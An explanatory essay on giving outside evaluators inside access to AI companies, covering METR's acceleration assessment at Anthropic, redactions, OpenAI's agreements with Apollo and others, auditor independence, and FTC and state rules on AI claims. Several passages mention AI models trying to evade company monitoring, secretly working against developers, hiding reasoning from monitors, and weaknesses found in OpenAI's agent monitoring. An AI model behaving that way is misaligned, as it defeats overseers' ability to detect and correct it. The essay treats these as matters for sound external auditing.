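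## Giving outside evaluators access inside an AI company

A hospital can test a sepsis program on its newest patients, and a software company can test a coding model on last month's bugs, but neither can check a developer's claims about what happens inside its own laboratory. A developer may claim that training didn't reward a model for deceiving people, or that the models its engineers use have never tried to get round the company's monitoring. The evidence for these claims is in training records, activity logs, unreleased models and the memories of staff, which a customer with an ordinary account can't see, however many tests they run.

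The developer could publish everything, but Brundage and colleagues argue that some details are legitimately confidential and that many need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's private books and publishing an opinion on them. This works only if the auditors see enough of the books and are willing to report the problems they find.

### What each level of access adds

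Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits of the leading AI developers by how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
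| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company might claim that its models have never tried to evade monitoring while working for its staff. At AAL-1, auditors might test this by setting up situations that tempt the models to try, and by reading the company's summary of what its monitors have caught. At AAL-2, they might search the activity logs themselves and ask engineers about incidents that aren't in the summary. But they would still be trusting the company to hand over all the logs, unless they had some way to confirm that the logs account for everything the company's computers had done.

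A higher level of access isn't always more useful. A buyer who wants to know whether a model writes good code will learn more by trying it on the buyer's own code than by interviewing the developer's staff for months.

Access to underlying data can also expose simple mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's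 evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then looked at the harder question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders see only the models a company releases, and the company may already be using better ones.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models and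 had not asked to, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for these models, though it could have spot-checked them by running a few of the benchmarks itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

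Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choices about how to do the analysis. When METR varied its assumption about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later increase. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

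The unreleased models were probably the most useful thing METR saw. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that account, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. He adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it is hard to accuse them of bias towards finding it.

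### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than AI, such as hiring more researchers, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power for training at a faster rate. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This was a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the figure.

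"Eighty percent of the acceleration" is easy to misread. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the acceleration is the extra 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would now be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace. AI is therefore multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. In general, if the pace has risen by a factor r and AI accounts for a share s of the increase,

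AI's multiplier = r / (1 + (1 − s)(r − 1))

With s fixed at 80 percent, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for r gives a multiplier of about 1.2 to 2.1. Researchers were already using some AI in 2024 and 2025, so its full effect compared with using no AI would be larger.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One reason for caution is that programmers in METR's earlier trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Even if the estimate were accurate, it wouldn't mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose an experiment takes five days of writing code and five days of waiting for a model to train. If AI cuts the coding time to a twelfth, or less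 than half a day, the experiment still takes nearly five and a half days, and the researcher finishes experiments only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Whether METR contradicted Anthropic

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Three months later, METR's estimate was "about twice". The figures apply to different dates and measure different things, so they need not conflict.

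| Statement | Period covered | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Models as of 15 July | How much AI speeds up its research | Less than 2 |
| The private version of that report | Models as of 15 July | How much AI speeds up its research | Just under 2, though possibly over |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | September | The speedup, as Mowshowitz reports it | At least 1.5 |
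| METR's overall judgement, November | October | Improvement on well-specified tasks, from all causes, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2, and 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The September figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with all the others. The public August figure covers only AI's contribution, and METR's estimates imply a contribution of about 1.7, which is also less than 2. Faster research doesn't always speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers may use up the easy improvements first.

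Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's report gives a better case for saying that the public was misled by omission. METR had access to the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 for one leading indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

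KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR was right, because a reader of the public version would reasonably have assumed that Anthropic was some way below 2, when the company thought it might already be above that.

The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking only for herself, thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed by November. Anthropic wrote these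 thresholds and decides when it has reached them, so an outsider's opinion on a borderline case is useful.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions, but it reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of its forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. METR did publish a table of what it had seen but could not describe.

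Readers are therefore relying on METR's judgement about whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But according to its summary, as translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its final view. Another expert with the same evidence might well have reached a different conclusion.

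Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk that worried METR.

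This argument deserves some weight. If one change to Anthropic's training method had produced much of the improvement, publishing a description of it would let every competitor copy it, including those that spend less on safety. A company also shouldn't publish the gaps in its monitoring before it has closed them. And a company will show evaluators fewer private documents if it expects all of them to become public.

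Confidentiality is a reason to hide what Anthropic's researchers had discovered, and perhaps how much it had helped, but it is a poor reason to prefer "not yet by a factor of 2" to "roughly 2". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the company, since rapid progress attracts investors but alarms regulators. That uncertainty is a reason to want a second opinion on the redactions.

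Anthropic could keep its secrets and still let someone check METR's reasoning. A second evaluator could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agrees. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Anthropic could also publish the evidence that was redacted after a year or two, when competitors would have less use for it.

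Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. To make METR's work easier to check, Anthropic would need to define how it measures speedup, state the baseline period, and separate AI's contribution from that of hiring and computing power. Another central estimate near 2 would add little without those details.

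Anthropic also dropped part of the assessment halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. When a company prevents a financial auditor from examining part of its accounts, the auditor is supposed to qualify its opinion, and readers take this as a warning. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know not to cite its report as evidence of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety.

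### The agreements of October and November

The redactions in the November assessment don't show how Anthropic's current terms for evaluators will work, because the assessment began before Anthropic agreed to them. Anthropic announced the new terms, which give METR "employee-like access", on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

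Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the categories as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. If that list is complete, Anthropic could no longer redact much of what it removed from the November report, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. But Anthropic's announcement describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so it may interpret the categories more broadly. METR's first report under the new terms should help show whether it does.

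Only METR has this much access. Anthropic places other evaluators in two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Its published work therefore deserves more caution than METR's, since readers won't know whether Anthropic has withheld permission for anything.

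On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Apollo has the most detailed published arrangement:

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
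| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, records and monitoring systems |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
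| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Formal confirmation of this kind is called attestation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI attests to it. Otherwise, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

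There is a reasonable case for the rule, since the engineer may be mistaken and a statement that OpenAI has formally confirmed is stronger evidence than a rumour from one employee. But interviews are most valuable for learning what nobody wrote down, which is also what Apollo will find hardest to establish on its own. Readers should pay close attention to any attestation that OpenAI refuses.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that models don't do so even in demanding tests, that they haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough to be proved false, unlike "the model is safe". The evidence for the third claim depends partly on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, the absence of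 recorded attempts would be weak evidence that it had never tried.

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. In an exercise over the summer, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified the fixes OpenAI later announced.

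Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's staff, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a buyer shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators and give them employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but rightly argues that they don't meet this pledge. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. An employee who noticed something odd in another team's records could usually look into it, but an assessor with access to selected material would have to ask for those records. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its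 commitments under September's White House accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. It also calls them a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge later.

Outside evaluators also need enough people to use their access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, since reading its internal documents could take up most of their time. His company sells security services, but his point is sound. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but a report on those questions doesn't show that everything else is safe.

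### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for sixteen years and kept permanent staff in Enron's Houston headquarters. Few outside auditors have had better access. Yet Andersen approved accounts in which Enron hid debts and inflated its profits, partly through deals with partnerships that its finance chief ran. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and a few weeks later it filed for bankruptcy.

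Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. An investigation for Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the deals that later brought Enron down, so Andersen was auditing deals it had helped to arrange. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen's experts could see the problem, but the firm had a lot to lose by pressing Enron about it.

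Enron is an extreme case, but there is also experimental evidence that who pays an auditor matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the rechecking.

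By these standards, METR is fairly independent of the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and had a colleague who didn't share it review that person's work.

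Even an evaluator funded by donations can depend on a company for access. If Anthropic stopped letting METR in, METR would still have its donations but could no longer do this kind of work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An agreement that guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the findings, would reduce the pressure to avoid criticism.

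Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of a serious problem at 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 percent. A company that has read their earlier work can hire the one who would say 2 percent, and the public will hear that estimate from an expert who sincerely believes it. This is the same selection problem as the sepsis vendor choosing the best of twenty versions. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, and an outside body to supervise the auditors.

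More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that deals with all three issues. Several of them work for evaluators and would benefit from more demand for their services, but the conditions mostly bind the evaluators too. The signatories ask for five things:

- Evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings.
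- Several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
- Publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or intellectual property.
- Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding when findings are unflattering.
- The same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

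Anthropic's October terms come close to meeting the last condition, while OpenAI's are further away. Goodfire's arrangement meets the first condition poorly because the work is mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator whose client might buy it has a conflict of interest to disclose.

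Anthropic's redactions in November would meet the third condition, as the signatories wrote it, only if the company later publishes the evidence. The signatories accept intellectual property as a reason for redaction, so their main disagreement with Anthropic would be over how long the redactions last.

### Questions to ask of an evaluator's report

A hospital or a school will never have its own staff inside an AI company, but it can read the reports of those who do. These questions should help it decide how much a report is worth:

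- Which claim did the evaluator check, for which models, and on what date? A finding about models from July may not apply to the one on sale in November.
- What did the evaluator measure itself, and what did the company supply? METR's calculations at Anthropic were its own, but the benchmark scores were not.
- What did the evaluator ask for and not get? This includes any part of the work that the company cancelled.
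- Did the company remove evidence that the main conclusion depends on? If so, has any other independent person seen it?
- Could the evaluator publish without permission, including what it learned from staff?
- Who chose the evaluator, who paid it, and what else does it receive from the company or hope to receive?
- Did the company see a draft, and what changed afterwards? After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR published both its original review and its updated one, so readers could compare them.
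- If the evaluator found a flaw, has it tested the repair, or is it repeating the company's word that the flaw is fixed?

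## What the law requires before a claim is made

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access by agreement, and either company could end its arrangement. A developer cannot opt out when a law requires evidence, but laws differ in when anyone examines it.

Some products need permission before sale, as US drugs have since 1962, so someone outside the company reads the evidence first. Under advertising law, a seller can make a claim without approval but breaks the law if it has no evidence for the claim when making it. Usually nobody outside the company sees that evidence unless an agency investigates, often after customers have paid.

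Liability is cheaper to administer, and it lets a seller with a good product start selling immediately. It works best when a disappointed customer has lost only money, and it would have done little for the people poisoned by Elixir Sulfanilamide. Most US claims about AI fall under this model, though some medical software also needs FDA clearance.

### A reasonable basis

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising in the United States. Its substantiation doctrine requires a seller to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it (FTC, 1984). The FTC reasons that an advertisement implies the seller has grounds for its claims, and that people would rely on a claim less if they knew it was a guess. A seller who is guessing has therefore deceived its customers even if the guess turns out to be right.

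Suppose the sepsis vendor publishes the claim "detects eight in ten cases" before testing its program, and a good trial six months later confirms the figure. The vendor still broke the law when it published the claim. The FTC may consider the later trial when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek, and it accepts that suing over a claim that has proved true is often inappropriate. But it won't postpone action while a company looks for evidence.

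The evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least those tests. If an ad cites no particular evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field think reasonable. For the sepsis vendor, the standard should be high, because a false claim could lead to deaths and running the program silently on a hospital's live data costs little compared with a drug trial. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health benefits or safety features. A claim that a chatbot doubles the speed of writing birthday cards would need much less evidence.

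Sellers also need evidence for what a reasonable reader would infer from the advertisement. A hospital would assume that "eight in ten cases" meant cases on ordinary wards, so a result from records the vendor had selected and tidied would not be enough.

Because the doctrine covers only objective claims, it gives vendors a reason to be vague. A vendor must test a product before calling it "98 percent accurate", but "one of the most trusted" is closer to an opinion. Buyers therefore have another reason to restate the claim precisely and have the vendor sign it, which makes it much harder for the vendor to argue later that it never promised anything specific.

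### An AI detector and a robot lawyer

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. Its website advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and described the tool as trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half of them written by ChatGPT.

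The students had also published their test results. The 98.3 percent came from academic text. On other writing, their best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model detected only 53.2 percent of the AI-written text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. It had applied a real figure from one population to another, as had the writers who cited Porter and Jick on addiction.

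The FTC's statement that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" is true only of AI-written text. If the two lower figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have correctly identified about 96 percent of the human texts, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

That still isn't good enough for a school. Suppose 20 of 100 essays are AI-written. The detector would flag about 11 of them and about 3 of the 80 that students wrote themselves, so about one in four accused students would be innocent. If the detector were right 98.3 percent of the time on both kinds of essay, about one in fifteen accused students would be innocent.

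DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check its quality and accuracy. Workado, by contrast, cited a test that someone else had run, but misquoted it.

Both companies settled:

| Term | DoNotPay, January 2025 | Workado, August 2025 |
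|---|---|---|
| Payment | $193,000 | None listed |
| Future claims | Must not advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence | Must not make claims about how well its AI detectors work without competent and reliable evidence at the time |
| Notice | To people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 | By email to eligible customers |

Workado must also keep its evidence and, according to the FTC, submit a compliance report after one year and annually for the next three. The version of the order published for comment, in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), had a 20-year term. It would also require Workado to post a description of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which would help buyers even more. Buyers can ask any vendor for such a description themselves.

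The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though breaking an FTC order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. It is unclear how much testing an AI company needs to support a claim. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the standards are still developing but will likely require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

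Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports, because it decided that the facts alleged did not break the law. But the Rytr case was about a tool that could write fake reviews and did not involve an accuracy claim. The commissioners unanimously approved the Workado order a month after the plan appeared, which suggests that they still supported the substantiation rule.

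The FTC has since turned to much larger companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an investigation of possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, which a senior official confirmed on 30 September. The agency then subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, though a subpoena is not a finding that either company misled anyone. According to an Axios source quoted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants some of their marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. It could then compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew at the time.

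### Whether large fines deter

Drug companies have paid far more than DoNotPay did for promoting products for uses the evidence didn't support. David Franklin, a microbiologist, joined Parke-Davis in 1996 to help market Neurontin, the drug in the STEPS trial. The FDA had approved Neurontin only as an additional epilepsy treatment for when a first drug did not fully control the seizures. Franklin alleged that the company promoted it for migraine, bipolar disorder and attention-deficit disorder, with little or no evidence, and paid doctors to prescribe it. He left after four months and sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud involving public money.

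In *Franklin v. Parke-Davis*, Franklin argued that the company's promotion of Neurontin for unapproved uses had caused Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay for prescriptions it did not cover. The company replied that he had to prove it had lied about the drug. Judge Patti Saris disagreed in 2003, ruling that he had to show only that the marketing had led to the improper payments, not that Neurontin failed to treat migraine. This liability case was easier to win because the drug approval system had already defined what the company could promote. AI companies have no list of approved uses that limits what they can promote.

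Courts have since given companies more freedom in what they say about their products. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the FDA could not stop Amarin from making truthful statements about an unapproved use of its heart drug Vascepa.

Warner-Lambert, which owned Parke-Davis, pleaded guilty in 2004 and agreed to pay a $240 million criminal fine and $190 million in civil damages, for a total of $430 million. Franklin received about $24.6 million. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, sold nearly $2.7 billion of Neurontin in 2003, so the settlement equaled about two months of sales.

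GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion in a 2012 settlement, about a third of it in criminal penalties. It pleaded guilty to promoting two antidepressants for uses the FDA had not approved. It had promoted Paxil, the drug in Study 329, for children and teenagers, and Wellbutrin for uses such as weight loss. It also admitted failing to give the FDA safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia. The New York Times, citing IMS Health, put sales of the three drugs over the years covered by the settlement at $27.9 billion.

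A company that cares only about money will obey the law if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine and G is the profit from the offence. Suppose that illegal promotion accounted for a fifth of GlaxoSmithKline's $27.9 billion in sales, and that 30 percent of this was profit. The gain would be about $1.7 billion, and a $3 billion fine would deter the company only if it expected at least a 56 percent chance of paying.

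Delay weakens the threat further, and Franklin's case took eight years. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $3 billion fine due in eight years costs it only $1.4 billion today. If the profits came early, even the certainty of that fine would not be enough to deter it. This example shows only that a record fine can still be too small, because the actual share of sales due to illegal promotion is unknown and companies also face private lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

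Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded in Health Affairs in 2011 that the Neurontin prosecution had not deterred unapproved use of the drug. Unapproved use is an imperfect measure of deterrence, because doctors can legally prescribe a drug for unapproved uses without any encouragement from its maker. Pfizer agreed to a compliance programme in the 2004 settlement, and still paid $2.3 billion in 2009 over its promotion of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. But it had stopped selling Bextra in 2005, so most of that promotion came before the programme could have had much effect.

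Fines of this size probably don't deter enough by themselves, because shareholders pay them years after the managers responsible have collected their bonuses. GlaxoSmithKline's settlement partly addressed this by requiring a system for reclaiming bonuses from executives involved in serious misconduct. Lawsuits also uncover documents, such as the ones that exposed STEPS.

### What AI developers must disclose

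Newer statutes apply directly to AI developers. They require certain disclosures and restrict false ones, but none of the statutes below requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

| Law | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
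| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and risk assessments, and report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; application rules due by 1 May 2027 | AI auditors can apply for official recognition |
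| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; ban on unregistered auditors from 1 January 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state AI laws must register |

SB 53 comes closest to the FTC's rule because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessment of these risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore comply without any outside test, provided it says that there wasn't one. The law also protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

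The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The EU can fine such a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law anywhere made outside evaluations compulsory. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, is an exception if child safety counts, since it requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Illinois's SB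 315 may be another, so its current text is worth checking before relying on NPR's statement.

Neither of California's two audit laws requires an audit. Under SB 813, auditors who demonstrate expertise can become "independent verification organizations". The version of the bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have protected developers of certified models from civil lawsuits over harm. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the final law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change is sensible because full immunity would have given developers less reason to fix dangers that auditors had missed.

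AB 1405 regulates the auditors. They can't review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, and they must keep the records for ten years. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to speed up both laws. Mondaq gives two different dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Newsom also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for advice on whether to place auditors inside AI companies and have them verify the companies' risk assessments.

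These audits cover the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, which may have nothing to do with how well its product works. The hospital would not learn from them whether its sepsis program catches 80 percent of cases.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work.

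The accord promises more outside checking than SB 53 requires, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally" binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or test method, so a company could choose a friendly evaluator and a narrow question and still say it had complied.

The promises could still have legal consequences under advertising law. If a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards, it has made an objective claim and needs evidence for it. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, even when no law required the company to make them. A customer who cares about the accord should ask for its commitments to be written into the sales contract.

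### Whether audits become paperwork

The main objection to audit laws is that they may produce documents without making anything safer. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, so a company that promises one easy test a year can pass an audit of whether it ran the test, while one that promises twenty hard tests may fail. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX was out of date even though an FAA review found no breach of the rules.

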